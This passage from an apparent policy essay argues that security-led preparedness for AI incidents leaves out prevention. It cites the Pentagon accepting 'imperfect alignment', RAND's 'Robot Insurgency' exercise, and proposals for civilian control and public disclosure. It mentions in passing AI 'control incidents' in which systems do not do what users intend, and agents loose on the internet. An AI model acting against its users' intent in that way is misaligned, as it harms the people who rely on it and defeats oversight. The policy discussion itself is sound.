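There are similar signs in AI policy. The government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and the NSA's tests of new models are classified. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in the survey report, the Pentagon judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" here means that AI doesn't reliably do what its users intend, which is how control incidents happen. If the Pentagon accepts more of that risk to move faster, it may cause some of the emergencies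 it is preparing for.

Exercises can narrow people's thinking by leaving out prevention. *The myth of preparedness*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, describes British training films in which a bomb goes off in a shopping centre or a nightclub and the participants take over from there. Because every exercise begins at the moment of the event, participants practise rescue and evacuation but never discuss whether somebody could have prevented the attack. RAND's Robot Insurgency likewise opens with the attack already under way, so nobody has to decide whether a developer should have let its agents onto the internet.

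The practical case for the security approach is that security agencies have staff on duty day and night, secure communications and experience of working with incomplete evidence. Some secrecy is also necessary, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Not all security professionals favour military answers. In the same survey, 96% of respondents said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 67% wanted to ban autonomous cyber operations.

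Governments could use these agencies' strengths and still limit the side effects. They could put a civilian in charge of the response unless there is an armed attack. They could also publish details of a flaw automatically, for example 90 days after the patch, and make exercise results public by default. CISA, for example, released its Cyber Storm report under a marking that lets anyone share it. The water agency could also start the scenario for its two-day exercise a week earlier, when a contractor asks to connect a new AI agent to the pump controls and somebody has to approve or refuse it.
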